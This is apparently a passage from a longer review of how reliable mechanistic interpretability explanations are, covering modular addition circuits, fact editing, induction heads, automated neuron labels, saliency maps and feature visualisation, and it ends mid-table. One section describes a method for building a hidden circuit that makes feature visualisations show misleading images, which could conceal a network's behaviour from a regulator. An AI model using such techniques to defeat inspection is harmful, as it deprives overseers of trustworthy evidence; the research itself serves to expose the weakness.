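Modular addition is the arithmetic of clocks, in which three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer to do it with 113 numbers instead of 12, so that 55 + 71 = 13, and explained how the network worked in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). The network places each number at an angle on a circle, adds the two angles and reads off the answer. It does this on several circles, and the numbers go round each one at a different rate,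 or frequency.

The explanation helped make sense of grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later learns to handle new ones. Nanda and colleagues measured the network's performance with only the key frequencies and with those frequencies removed. Both measures changed steadily before performance on new examples suddenly improved, so the circuit had been forming while that performance was still poor.

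Other writers have often retold this explanation. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the network as moving from rote memorisation to "principled understanding". *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) goes through the algorithm step by step and calls it clever.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that similar networks could use different algorithms. They called Nanda and colleagues' algorithm the Clock and described an alternative, the Pizza, in which the network averages the two inputs' points on a circle instead of adding their angles. On a clock face, 10 + 3 and 6 + 7 both make 1, and the midpoint between 10 and 3 lies on the same line through the centre as the midpoint between 6 and 7. All pairs with the same sum share such a line, so a network can find the answer by working out which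 slice of the circle the midpoint is in.

The Pizza has a weakness. The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are different. The network should therefore be less sure of its answer when the two numbers are nearly opposite. For a circle with frequency *w*, the logits for a candidate answer *c* should be

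Clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Zhong and colleagues tested both formulas on a network with constant attention, which always weights both numbers equally. When they isolated single circles, the Clock formula explained about 75 percent of the variation in the logits and the Pizza formula about 99 percent. Someone who knew only the Clock formula could have considered 75 percent a fairly good result.

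At this point, the Clock seemed true of the networks for which Nanda and colleagues had proposed it, and wrong only as a general account of modular addition. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) treats both algorithms as established and reports finding the Pizza again. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that Clock and Pizza networks follow the same general strategy. Each frequency narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and a few frequencies together leave only one. Similarly, a number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 must be 10.

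They still thought that the detailed circuits could be very different. Later that year, several of the same researchers examined two of Zhong and colleagues' own trained networks, looking at whole groups of neurons instead of single ones (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025, *On the geometry and topology of representations*). In the supposed Clock network, the inputs to these neurons formed the same filled disc as in the Pizza network, whereas the Clock algorithm would put them on the edge of a circle. They concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

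If they are right, the best-known explanation of modular addition was wrong even for the type of network it was meant to explain. Their argument assumes that each first-layer neuron responds to the two numbers through a simple sum of two waves, which several teams have found to be a good approximation. It also has to account for the large differences that Zhong and colleagues measured between the two networks. The logit for the right answer depended heavily on how far apart the numbers were in one network, and much less in the other.

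The circles have held up better than the explanations of what the network does with them. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) lists seven studies that found them and calls them a robust regularity, although only 34 percent of Zhong and colleagues' one-layer transformers had them by their strict criterion. A broader explanation of grokking, as a competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one, has also held up well. Barez and colleagues report that it predicted two new effects, which experiments confirmed. One was "ungrokking", in which a network loses its ability to handle new examples.

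Zhong and colleagues replaced one algorithm, the Clock, with a variety of algorithms, and the 2025 papers replaced that variety with a single algorithm, so revision did not always make the explanation messier. A reader who distrusted every tidy explanation would have been right about the Clock but might have been wrong to prefer the variety.

### Facts said to be stored in particular layers

Given the words "The Space Needle is located in the city of", GPT models reliably answer "Seattle". In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Kevin Meng and colleagues asked where a model stores such facts. They used a form of activation patching to find which activations mattered most for the answer, and the results pointed to MLPs in the middle layers. They then changed the weights of one such MLP with a method called ROME, which treats the layer as a memory that links a subject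 to facts about it.

After an edit, the model gave the new fact even when the question was worded differently, and facts about other subjects mostly stayed the same. ROME did about as well as other editing methods on a standard test. Meng and colleagues concluded that middle-layer MLPs can store facts. That conclusion easily leads to a simpler picture, in which a fact is stored in a specific place and researchers can change it there.

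Peter Hase, Mohit Bansal and two colleagues questioned that step in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). Many researchers had checked where a network stored something by editing that place and seeing whether the behaviour changed. They argued that a successful edit does not show that the place was necessary for the change, that it was the best place to edit, or that edits work better where the evidence for storage is stronger. They found that edits could work better in places that patching had not identified.

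For comparison, a newspaper editor can change what readers learn by altering the page just before it goes to print, even if the information came from a reporter's notes. A successful change therefore doesn't show where the information came from.

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applied the same tools to Mamba, a non-transformer language model. Partly because of Hase and colleagues' result, it tested edits to several sets of weights across the layers instead of assuming that patching had found the best place to edit.

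Meng and colleagues' narrower claim, that edits to these layers can change facts in a targeted way, still holds. Hase and colleagues did not prove that the facts are stored elsewhere, so the simple explanation may still be partly right. But successful editing is much weaker evidence for that explanation than it first seemed.

### Curve detectors rebuilt by hand

Some explanations have passed harder tests. Many image models have neurons in their early layers that respond to curves at particular angles. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Nick Cammarata and colleagues explained how one model, InceptionV1, builds these curve detectors out of detectors for simpler shapes. They then used their explanation to write the weights for new neurons by hand, without training, and the new neurons detected curves.

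This is a severe test because an explanation that leaves too much open can't be turned into working weights. Anyone building a network from the coset explanation would have to choose all the numbers that Wu and colleagues found it left open, and some choices would produce a network that often fails. Someone who only felt that they understood curve detection would probably discover on the first attempt that they didn't.

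Even so, a working copy shows only that the method described can detect curves. A different method might do it equally well, which is the problem of non-identifiability again. The explanation of InceptionV1 is convincing because it combines the copy with a detailed study of the weights the model had learned. Curve detection is also an early and fairly simple step in recognising an image, so this success is only weak evidence that anyone could rebuild a circuit for a more complex behaviour.

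### Illusion or ordinary progress

Scientists revise their explanations all the time, and most revisions look like progress. Wu and colleagues kept the patterns that both earlier teams had found, explained why they occur together, and solved a remaining puzzle. Zhong and colleagues could describe the Pizza algorithm only because Nanda and colleagues had already found the circles. This work would have gone more slowly if researchers had waited for a perfect explanation before publishing.

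Even when an explanation is a useful step, its authors can be too confident in it. Chughtai and colleagues wrote that they could "completely characterize" the circuits their networks learn. Stander and colleagues said they had completely reverse engineered theirs, although they also warned that researchers should treat proposed mechanisms as theories until they have tested them thoroughly. In both cases, much of the evidence fitted another explanation equally well. We would expect this kind of overconfidence if Trout's argument is right, but none of these papers measured anyone's sense of understanding. The researchers may have relied entirely on their experiments and overestimated what the experiments could show.

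Overconfidence in an explanation does more harm when later work relies on it. *IBCircuit* (2026), which proposes a new way to find circuits, tests the method partly by checking whether it reproduces circuits from earlier papers, including the indirect object circuit. This check is convenient, but if a published circuit is incomplete, a method that finds the missing parts will look worse than one that misses them.

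The indirect object circuit seems to be incomplete. When Zhang and colleagues enlarged it to reproduce more of the model's errors, they kept every original part, so they could not have found any of those parts unnecessary. Whether researchers generalise wrongly can also depend on which examples they start with. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, one circuit did much worse on a second sentence pattern than on the pattern it came from, but a circuit found on the second pattern scored 0.94 there and 0.93 on the first. Researchers could therefore have reached opposite conclusions about whether one circuit handles both patterns, depending on which pattern they started with.

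These cases don't give an error rate for circuit explanations. Researchers returned to permutations and modular addition because the tasks are small and the mathematics is well known, and a study that overturns an earlier result may be easier to publish than one that confirms it. Both make revisions look more common than they are. On the other hand, many explanations may remain unrevised because nobody has checked them, and explanations of large language models are harder to check than explanations of models trained on these small tasks. To estimate the rate, researchers would have to apply the same test to a random sample of published circuit explanations.

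## What naming a circuit or component adds to belief in it

Readers who have forgotten the details of a circuit explanation may still remember what its parts are called. Researchers use these names to point to a component so that others can find it, to summarise how it behaved in an experiment, or to assert what it does for the network as a whole.

Wang and colleagues' indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small includes head 9.9, which is head 9 in layer 9, counting from zero. The number only identifies the head, while the label "Name Mover" also summarises a finding that the head attends to a name and copies it in sentences made from 15 templates. A reader can easily take the label to mean that the head's function in any text is to move names, which experiments on those templates can't establish. "Backup Name Mover" is even easier to misread this way, because it describes what these heads do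 when an experimenter disables the Name Movers, but not what they do in ordinary use.

A reader can start by treating a name as a label for a component and end up treating it as a description of the component's function, even if nobody writes anything false. One team chooses a name that fits its results. The next team uses the name without restating the experimental conditions, and a third explains some new behaviour by saying that the named component is responsible.

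### Wishful mnemonics and suggestive definitions

In 1976, the AI researcher Drew McDermott criticised programmers for using "wishful mnemonics". Ireson-Paine, in a summary of McDermott's *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, explains that they chose names for what they wanted a program to do rather than what it did. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes McDermott's example of a researcher who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND". McDermott thought this begged the question and would mislead the researcher more than anyone else.

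McDermott's remedy was to replace the name with a meaningless symbol and see whether the program still looked impressive. *Truly Part of You*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, retells one of McDermott's examples. A program stores the idea that happiness is a state of mind as a link between two labels, HAPPINESS and STATE-OF-MIND. If someone renames the second label G1073, the program works as before, but few people would think it knows anything about happiness.

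The Name Mover Heads do fairly well on this test. If we call them G1073, they still attend to the indirect object and still copy names far more reliably than an average head. The programmers McDermott criticized named a part for the ability they hoped to build into it. Circuit researchers usually name a part after experimenting on it, so some evidence supports the name, but the name can still lead people to believe more than that evidence supports.

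Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, describe a related habit they call suggestive definition. A researcher gives a technical meaning to a term that already has an everyday one, such as "thought vector", which brings in the term's connotations without an argument for them. Later researchers then confuse readers whether they keep the term or replace it. Such terms can also make a problem look closer to solved than it is. "Reading comprehension" was once a grand challenge for AI, but came to mean making accurate predictions on particular datasets. In one of these datasets, a single sentence was enough to answer 73 percent of the questions.

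The field's own vocabulary has similar problems. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, find four uses of the term "mechanistic interpretability", ranging from research that identifies causal mechanisms to any research on AI interpretability. Williams and colleagues point out that "feature" can refer either to something inside a network, such as a direction in its activations, or to what that direction represents, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Someone who reads that a team has "found the Golden Gate Bridge feature" may not notice that the team is claiming both to have located a direction and to know what it represents, and that the second claim needs its own evidence.

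### The induction head

An induction head is an attention head that looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token, attends to the token that followed it, and makes the model more likely to output that following token again. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues write this pattern as [A][B] … [A] → [B] in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022).

Suppose a text reads "The Farrow inquiry ended in May. Critics of the Farrow", and treat each word as one token. The model can continue it as follows:

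1. A head in an earlier layer records at the position of "inquiry" that the previous token was "Farrow".
2. At the second "Farrow", the induction head looks for a position whose previous token was "Farrow", so it attends to "inquiry".
3. It copies "inquiry" to the output, which raises that token's logit.

The name comes from an analogy with inductive reasoning, since the head in effect predicts that whatever followed "Farrow" before is likely to follow it again. Even this name is slightly ambiguous, because the survey *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) uses "induction head" both for a kind of attention head and for the circuit of two heads.

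There are several ways to detect induction heads, and they needn't all pick out the same ones. In small networks without MLPs, researchers can analyse the weights. Olsson and colleagues found this much harder in large models, so they defined induction heads by how they behave on repeated sequences. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, show the model 50 random tokens, *r*₁ to *r*₅₀, and then the same tokens again, *r*′₁ to *r*′₅₀. A head's induction score adds up the attention it pays, from each token in the second copy, to the token that came next in the first copy:

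induction score = Σ attention(*r*′ᵢ → *r*ᵢ₊₁)

The score is a head's attention averaged over 1,000 random sequences and scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Because it measures only attention, a head could get a high score and copy nothing. Researchers have also ablated induction heads and tested descriptions of them with causal scrubbing.

A head that passes any of these tests may still do something else in ordinary text. In the indirect object circuit, for example, the Induction Heads help steer other heads away from "John" instead of predicting the word after it.

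### The claim about in-context learning

Olsson and colleagues also made the much larger claim that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning, in which a model uses earlier text to predict better without changing its weights. They measured in-context learning by comparing the model's loss on the 50th token of a text with its loss on the 500th. During training, induction heads formed at the same time as this measure suddenly improved.

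They were careful to grade their evidence by the size and type of model:

| Claim | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads do some of the in-context learning | strong, causal | strong, causal | medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads do most of it | strong, causal | medium, causal | medium, correlational |

Readers who know only the name will not know these grades. The 2024 survey states that people assume induction heads are critical to in-context learning because the two appear together. It also cites experiments that manipulated the heads and calls for more ablation studies, so it does not hide the uncertainty. But the name had become associated with in-context learning, even though the evidence for that link in large models was mostly correlational.

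Yin and Steinhardt tested that function in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They used "in-context learning" in its more common sense of few-shot learning, where the prompt gives several examples of a task and the model has to do the next one. They compared induction heads with function vector heads, whose outputs seem to encode which task the examples demonstrate.

To find function vector heads, researchers shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples so that the examples no longer showed the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. The heads that raised this probability most got the highest function vector scores.

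The top 2 percent of heads by induction score and the top 2 percent by function vector score did not overlap at all in seven of the models, and overlapped by 5 to 15 percent in the others. Yet in most models, the typical function vector head had a higher induction score than at least 90 percent of all heads, and the typical induction head ranked equally high on function vector score. Ablating the heads with the highest induction scores will therefore remove some heads that also carry function vectors.

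Yin and Steinhardt ablated induction heads but left the top function vector heads intact. This reduced few-shot accuracy about as much as ablating random heads did, at least in models with more than a billion parameters. Ablating function vector heads while leaving the top induction heads intact still reduced accuracy substantially. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

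By contrast, in models with more than 345 million parameters, ablating induction heads changed Olsson and colleagues' measure, the difference in loss, more than ablating function vector heads did, although the gap shrank as models grew. Yin and Steinhardt found that researchers had been using "in-context learning" for two abilities that depend on different heads, which does not overturn the original measurements. They propose calling the earlier measure "token-loss difference".

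The comparison somewhat favours function vector heads, because Yin and Steinhardt chose them for their causal effect on few-shot tasks, but chose induction heads for their attention to random tokens. Choosing and testing the heads on different tasks reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it. Induction heads may also matter more during training than afterwards. They appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, when few-shot accuracy also began to improve, whereas function vector heads appeared at around step 16,000. Many function vector heads started out as induction heads, and Yin and Steinhardt saw no head change in the opposite direction. They conjecture that the simpler mechanism helps a model learn the more complex one, and suggest testing this by removing induction heads during training.

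"Induction head" is still a good name for heads that continue repeated sequences, which have been found in models of many sizes. The evidence that these heads account for most of the token-loss difference in small models without MLPs is also still strong. But the name covers only part of an explanation, even for repeated sequences. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that a complete account of how a model continues "ABABA" would also have to explain how it recognises a repeating pattern and how it gets from attending to the earlier tokens to predicting "B".

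### Labels written by language models

Researchers studied induction heads closely before naming them. Nobody can do this for every neuron or feature of a large network, so researchers often use language models to write the labels. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills et al., OpenAI, 2023) introduced a well-known way to score such labels. GPT-4 read passages marked with the activations of one neuron in GPT-2 XL and wrote a short explanation of when that neuron activates. GPT-4 then used only the explanation to predict the neuron's activations on other passages, and the score was based on how well the predictions correlated with the real activations. Just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, or about one in 300, had explanations that scored at least 0.8.

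In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Jing Huang and colleagues (2023) tested two interpretations of these labels. Under the first, the neuron activates on all text that refers to a concept and on no other text. The label "years in the 1990s" would be wrong if the neuron activated on "1887" or stayed inactive on "1994". Under the second, the neuron plays a causal role in how the network uses the concept, so changing its activation should change outputs that depend on the concept. Even the labels that GPT-4 scored highest had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect of the kind the labels implied.

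A label that fails the strict "all and only" standard may still be a useful rough description. The weak causal effects may also be partly due to the neurons rather than the labels, because a network can spread a concept across many neurons, and changing one may then do little. But a correlation score would not have revealed either problem, and someone browsing a list of neurons sees only the labels.

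Later work has tried to label what a feature does as well as what activates it. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo et al., 2024) added a score based on intervening on a feature and checking whether the effect on the output is interpretable. This explained some features that other scores had missed. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh et al., 2025) found that labels written from the text that activates a feature failed to capture how the feature affects the model's output. Labels written from the tokens that the feature makes more likely captured this better, and combining both kinds of information worked best.

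A label for what activates a feature can differ from a label for how the feature affects the model's output, even when both are correct. For example, a feature might activate on the names of diseases and make the model more likely to recommend seeing a doctor. If the feature is labeled "diseases", a reader could reasonably expect strengthening it to make the model write about diseases. A label can also score well when the network has learned nothing, as with Heap and colleagues' random networks.

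### The global workspace

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic borrowed the name "global workspace" from neuroscience for a much larger structure. Global workspace theory holds that the brain has many specialised processors working in parallel outside awareness, and that information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace that many of them can read. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* argues that Anthropic's Claude models contain something with a similar function.

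Gurnee and colleagues looked for concepts that a model is in a position to put into words. For each layer *l*, they calculated how a small change to the residual stream **h** would affect the final layer, at the same position *t* and at every later position *t*′, and averaged this over 1,000 prompts:

*J*ₗ = average of ∂**h**(final, *t*′) / ∂**h**(*l*, *t*)

This, combined with the step that turns the final layer into logits, gives each vocabulary token a direction in each layer. Moving the activations in a token's direction makes the model more likely, on average, to say that token now or later. Gurnee and colleagues use "J-space" for the set of points you can reach by combining a few of these directions.

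They then tested whether the J-space has five properties of conscious access in people. The model should be able to report what is in the J-space, change it when instructed to, reason with it, and use it for many different tasks, while routine processing should go on without it. For instance, Claude answers "8" when asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The word "spider" appears in neither the question nor the answer, but its direction is active in the middle layers. When the team replaced it with the direction for "ant", the answer became "6". Such swaps produced the expected answer on 70 percent of 50 similar questions in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

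A more demanding test compared the J-space with the rest of a concept's representation. The team represented concepts using a separate method, split each representation into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it, and then swapped one part or the other.

| What the team swapped | New item among the top five when the model names its choice | New answer ranked first on two-step questions |
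|---|---|---|
| The token directions themselves | 88% | 60% |
| The part of the concept inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| The part outside the J-space | 5% | 28% |

The part inside the J-space made up only about 6 or 7 percent of the variation in the first test and 10 to 15 percent in the second. When the team also prevented the concept from re-entering the J-space, the 28 percent figure fell to 6 percent. This is good evidence that a small part of the model's activity has an unusually large effect on its reports and some of its reasoning.

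The evidence for sharing information across tasks is weaker. Gurnee and colleagues swapped concepts such as "France" and "China" in prompts asking for a capital, a language or a continent, among other things. The swap produced the correct answer for the new concept in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. It worked well for countries and poorly for number words.

The evidence on routine processing depends partly on how researchers define "automatic". When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "Spanish" with "French", Claude named a French author instead of a Spanish-language one, but still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. They call tasks that don't need the J-space "automatic", and suggest that this could define automatic processing in a language model. Under that definition, no experiment could find an automatic task that needs the J-space. Comparing the model with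 people is informative only if researchers decide which tasks are automatic before running the experiment.

Gurnee and colleagues also list ways the model differs from the theory. It has no clearly separate processors competing to enter the workspace, and information passes forward through its layers once instead of looping. Their method finds only concepts that a single token can express, and may miss parts of the workspace in early layers. They take no position on whether the model has subjective experience.

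The team also gave the structure a neutral name, "J-space", so anyone can apply McDermott's test by substituting it for "global workspace". Every percentage above stays the same. But the borrowed name was useful because it suggested experiments. Global workspace theory predicts that an ambiguous input will settle suddenly on one interpretation as it enters the workspace. To test this, the team blended the vectors for two countries in varying proportions. In early layers, the activations changed gradually with the proportions. From a little over a third of the way through the network, where other measurements had placed the start of the workspace, the activations switched sharply from one country to the other.

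The name also suggests consciousness to readers who never see the list of differences. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a post for general readers, opens by describing which of the reader's brain activity is consciously accessible. Anthropic invited comments from Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the global workspace theory of the brain. They titled their commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026), adding the word "conscious", which is not in the paper's title.

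### Experiments on irrelevant detail and on names

None of these cases measures whether a name changes what people believe, and the closest evidence comes from psychology. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Deena Weisberg, Frank Keil and colleagues gave people descriptions of 18 psychological phenomena, each with either a good explanation or one that only restated the phenomenon. Each explanation came in a plain version and a version with neuroscience that added nothing to its logic. One phenomenon was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The neuroscience version included the claim that brain scans linked this to frontal lobe circuitry involved in self-knowledge.

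People rated how satisfying each explanation was from −3 to 3. Among 81 people with no training in neuroscience, the irrelevant material raised the average rating of bad explanations from −0.73 to 0.16, but made little difference to good ones. Twenty-two students in a cognitive neuroscience course also preferred explanations with the irrelevant material. The 48 experts did not, and they rated good explanations lower with it than without it.

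Circuit researchers may be as good as the neuroscience experts at noticing when a technical detail explains nothing, but those experts could draw on established knowledge of what neuroscience findings mean. Many readers of circuit research are more like the students, because they know enough to follow the terms but not enough to tell whether the terms explain anything.

It is less clear that technical words themselves cause the effect. The explanations with neuroscience were also longer. In a later study, *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* (2015), Weisberg and colleagues found that length and neuroscience each made explanations more satisfying, and that a plain reference to the brain worked as well as neuroscience jargon. In *The seductive allure is a reductive allure* (2016), Emily Hopkins and colleagues tested explanations from several sciences. People preferred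 explanations that mentioned smaller parts or more basic processes, even when these were irrelevant. Circuit explanations nearly always mention smaller parts, so they might gain some appeal this way whatever researchers call those parts.

In *The explanatory effect of a label*, Clint Giffin, Daniel Wilkenfeld and Tania Lombrozo (2017) gave people explanations of someone's behaviour that appealed to a tendency or condition, and varied only whether it had a name. People found the explanations with names more satisfying. In a further experiment, people inferred that a named category had some underlying cause that united its members and produced the behaviour, which may explain why names made the explanations more satisfying.

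That inference closely resembles treating a summary of an attention head's behaviour as a statement of its function. The inference is often reasonable, since people tend to name things that belong together, but it fails when the name only redescribes what it is supposed to explain. These experiments measured how satisfying people found explanations, not whether they believed them, and did not involve neural networks.

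### Why researchers still need names

Shared names for heads make it easier to tell whether two teams have found the same thing. Yin and Steinhardt could compare induction heads across 12 models because earlier researchers had given them a name and a behaviour that anyone could measure, and because a widely used software package included the test. The shared name also helped researchers see that they disagreed about in-context learning. Despite their criticisms, Lipton and Steinhardt accept that suggestive terms can inspire useful research if researchers qualify them properly. The experiment with blended countries is a good example.

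A purely descriptive name would avoid most misunderstandings, but few people would want to write "head in the top 2 percent for attention on repeated random tokens" instead of "induction head" every time. A short name does little harm if the test used to assign it is easy to find and researchers repeat that test before using the name in a new model. They would still need separate evidence to say what the component does in that model.

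## What pictures of features and circuits show and what viewers infer

Many readers see a picture of a network's features before they read any argument about them, whether it's a heat map, a synthetic image, a list of examples or a diagram of boxes and arrows. A program computes each picture, but people decide what it computes and which results to publish. Viewers can't see those decisions in the picture, so they may mistake it for a direct view of the network.

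### Heat maps over images

A saliency map is a heat map that marks the pixels that mattered most to an image classifier's answer. The simplest kind uses a gradient. If *S*(**x**) is the classifier's score for "bird" on an image **x**, the map is

*E*(**x**) = ∂*S* / ∂**x**

so a pixel is bright if a small change to it would change the score a lot. These maps tend to look noisy, and researchers have invented many variants. One multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's own value. Another, integrated gradients, adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Guided Backpropagation discards negative values as it works back through the network.

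None of these maps shows how the network combines pixels. A bright patch on a bird's head means the score is sensitive to those pixels, but a viewer may conclude that the network has recognised a head.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back, and redrew the maps at each stage. The plain gradient maps changed, as they should, but the Guided Backpropagation maps did not, even when every weight was random.

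In another test, they trained networks on images with shuffled labels. The networks memorised more than 95 percent of the training labels but did no better than chance on new images. For a handwritten zero, Guided Backpropagation still marked most of the digit as supporting the answer, as it might for a network trained on correct labels.

A saliency map looks convincing because it picks out the object. Adebayo and colleagues found that such maps looked strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks outlines in an image without using a classifier. Some mapping methods would draw the outline of a bird whatever the network had learned, yet a viewer who sees that outline naturally infers that the network was responding to the bird.

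Viewers could still make out the bird in maps from integrated gradients and gradient-times-input after several parts of the network had random weights, because both methods multiply by the image itself. Where the image is black, for instance, the product is zero whatever the gradient is. But the randomisation had scrambled which pixels counted for the answer and which against it, and the rank correlation between the old and new maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

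Numerical measures can be as misleading as pictures. When Adebayo and colleagues ignored the plus and minus signs, the rank correlation and a standard measure of structural similarity both stayed high. But maps that used different colours for positive and negative values made some of the changes visible.

*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) counts only two of the methods as fully passing the tests. Researchers still use the tests on new methods. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, randomises the layers of its own network and reports that the maps change greatly. This result is only partly reassuring, because a map can depend on the weights and still be wrong about which pixels determined the answer.

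### Images made to excite a unit

A saliency map applies to only one image. To learn what a unit responds to in general, researchers often use feature visualisation. In these studies, a unit is usually a channel, which is a group of neurons that respond to the same pattern in different parts of an image. A program starts with random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase the unit's activation. This alone would produce noisy images, so researchers add constraints that make them look more natural.

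These synthetic images seem better than photographs at separating features that usually occur together. Dogs' eyes nearly always appear in photographs with dogs' faces, so photographs may not reveal which of the two excites a unit. A synthetic image that contains only eyes suggests that the unit responds to eyes, but the image leaves out whatever excites the unit less strongly, and the added constraints partly determine how it looks.

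In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested how well synthetic feature visualizations help people predict what excites a unit in InceptionV1. Ten participants saw images that excite a unit strongly and images that excite it very little, then chose which of two new photographs would excite it strongly. They were right 82 percent of the time after seeing synthetic images and 92 percent of the time after seeing photographs, which the team had included only as a baseline.

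A second experiment with 23 people found a bigger gap, 72 percent compared with 91 percent. Participants who knew about this kind of network did no better than those who didn't. People did only slightly better on units researchers had picked as easy to interpret than on random ones, and the difference could have been due to chance. So choosing attractive examples for publication, a common worry about these images, seems to have mattered little here.

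Photographs helped participants more than synthetic images did. When participants answered correctly, they were also more often highly confident with photographs and answered about 3.7 seconds faster than with synthetic images. This is further evidence against the strong version of Trout's claim, but it fits the weak version, because participants learned after every answer whether they had been right.

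Photographs may have had an unfair advantage because the test images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues defend this choice on the grounds that people mainly want to know how networks handle real images. That is reasonable, but participants may sometimes have matched photographs by a general likeness without working out what excites the unit.

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) used a harder test. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly excites a unit and covered a different area of each with a square patch. One patch reduced the unit's activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to say which copy excited the unit more. This is close to Ylikoski's test of understanding, since participants had to predict how changing the image would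 affect the unit.

| What participants saw beforehand | Correct choice between two photographs | Correct choice between two covered copies |
|---|---|---|
| No pictures | close to 50% | 60% |
| Synthetic images | 82% | 67% |
| Photographs | 92% | 66–67% |

People who had seen no pictures did better than chance on the covered copies, probably because they could guess that covering something prominent would matter. Always choosing the copy with the main object uncovered would have been correct 63 percent of the time. People who saw synthetic images did about seven percentage points better than those who saw no pictures, and about four points better than this simple rule. Synthetic images had no detectable advantage over photographs, although they were supposed to be especially good at showing causes.

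Two of the researchers also took the test and scored only one to six points higher than the 250 or so online participants in the main experiment, which suggests that carelessness doesn't explain the participants' scores. The test does have limits, since a square patch is a crude way to remove a feature and scores varied a lot between units. People did well, for example, on one unit that seemed to respond to yellow and black. The pictures may give a real understanding of some units and almost none of others, and a viewer who found them all equally vivid would have trouble telling which units they understood.

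*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) showed that a developer can deliberately make feature visualisations deceptive. The team added a small classifier that distinguishes photographs from synthetic images with 99.49 percent accuracy. They then built a unit that copies one existing unit when the input is a photograph and another when it is synthetic. Suppose the first responds to feathers and the second to doughnuts. Feature visualisation starts from noise and never uses a photograph, so it produces a doughnut, even though the new unit ignores doughnuts in photographs.

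Researchers used an added circuit to manipulate the feature visualisations of every unit in the last layer of InceptionV1, and the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent. With a small change to the circuit, they could make the visualisation show the Mona Lisa. Someone could use the same method to hide what a network does from a regulator who relied on these pictures.

Most researchers have no reason to suspect sabotage, so Geirhos and colleagues also examined an ordinary InceptionV1. They compared the activations caused by a synthetic image of a class, such as cats, with those caused by photographs of the same class. Through the first two-thirds of the network, these activations were roughly as dissimilar as those caused by photographs of different classes. They became more similar only in the last third.

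They also proved a limit on what such pictures can guarantee. Let *f*(**x**) be a unit's activation on an input **x**, and suppose a viewer knows only the inputs that give its highest and lowest values, and what those values are. The viewer can always guess the midpoint, and the error will be at most half the range:

|*f*(**x**) − (*f*max + *f*min)/2| ≤ (*f*max − *f*min)/2

Without strong further assumptions about the unit, no other way of using the pictures guarantees a smaller error. Knowing that *f* is part of a neural network doesn't help. For any unit, some other unit has the same two extreme images but behaves very differently in between.

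This proof concerns the worst case. Real units are evidently better behaved, or Borowski and colleagues' participants could not have scored 82 percent. But nobody can tell from the picture alone whether a particular unit is well behaved. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisation to explore a network, but not to confirm an explanation of it.

### Lists of top examples

Photographs did at least as well as synthetic images, but real examples can still give an incomplete picture. Researchers who study language models often run many texts through the model and list the ones that activate a neuron or feature most. The list leaves out all the weaker activations and any kind of text that the collection doesn't contain.

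Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found that the same neuron can seem to mean different things in different collections of text. Among Quora questions, neuron 221 in BERT's last layer responded most to those about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia sentences, it responded most to those that began with dates, such as "On 15 September 1940", and among sentences from novels, to those about people taking things out of pockets, coats and briefcases. A researcher who used only one of these collections could have given the neuron a sensible name and had no reason to doubt it.

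The team then looked at lists of ten sentences without knowing whether each list held top examples or a random selection. Two people checked each list for a pattern.

| How the team chose the ten sentences | Lists in which both people found a pattern |
|---|---|
| Top examples for a neuron | 20 of 25 (80%) |
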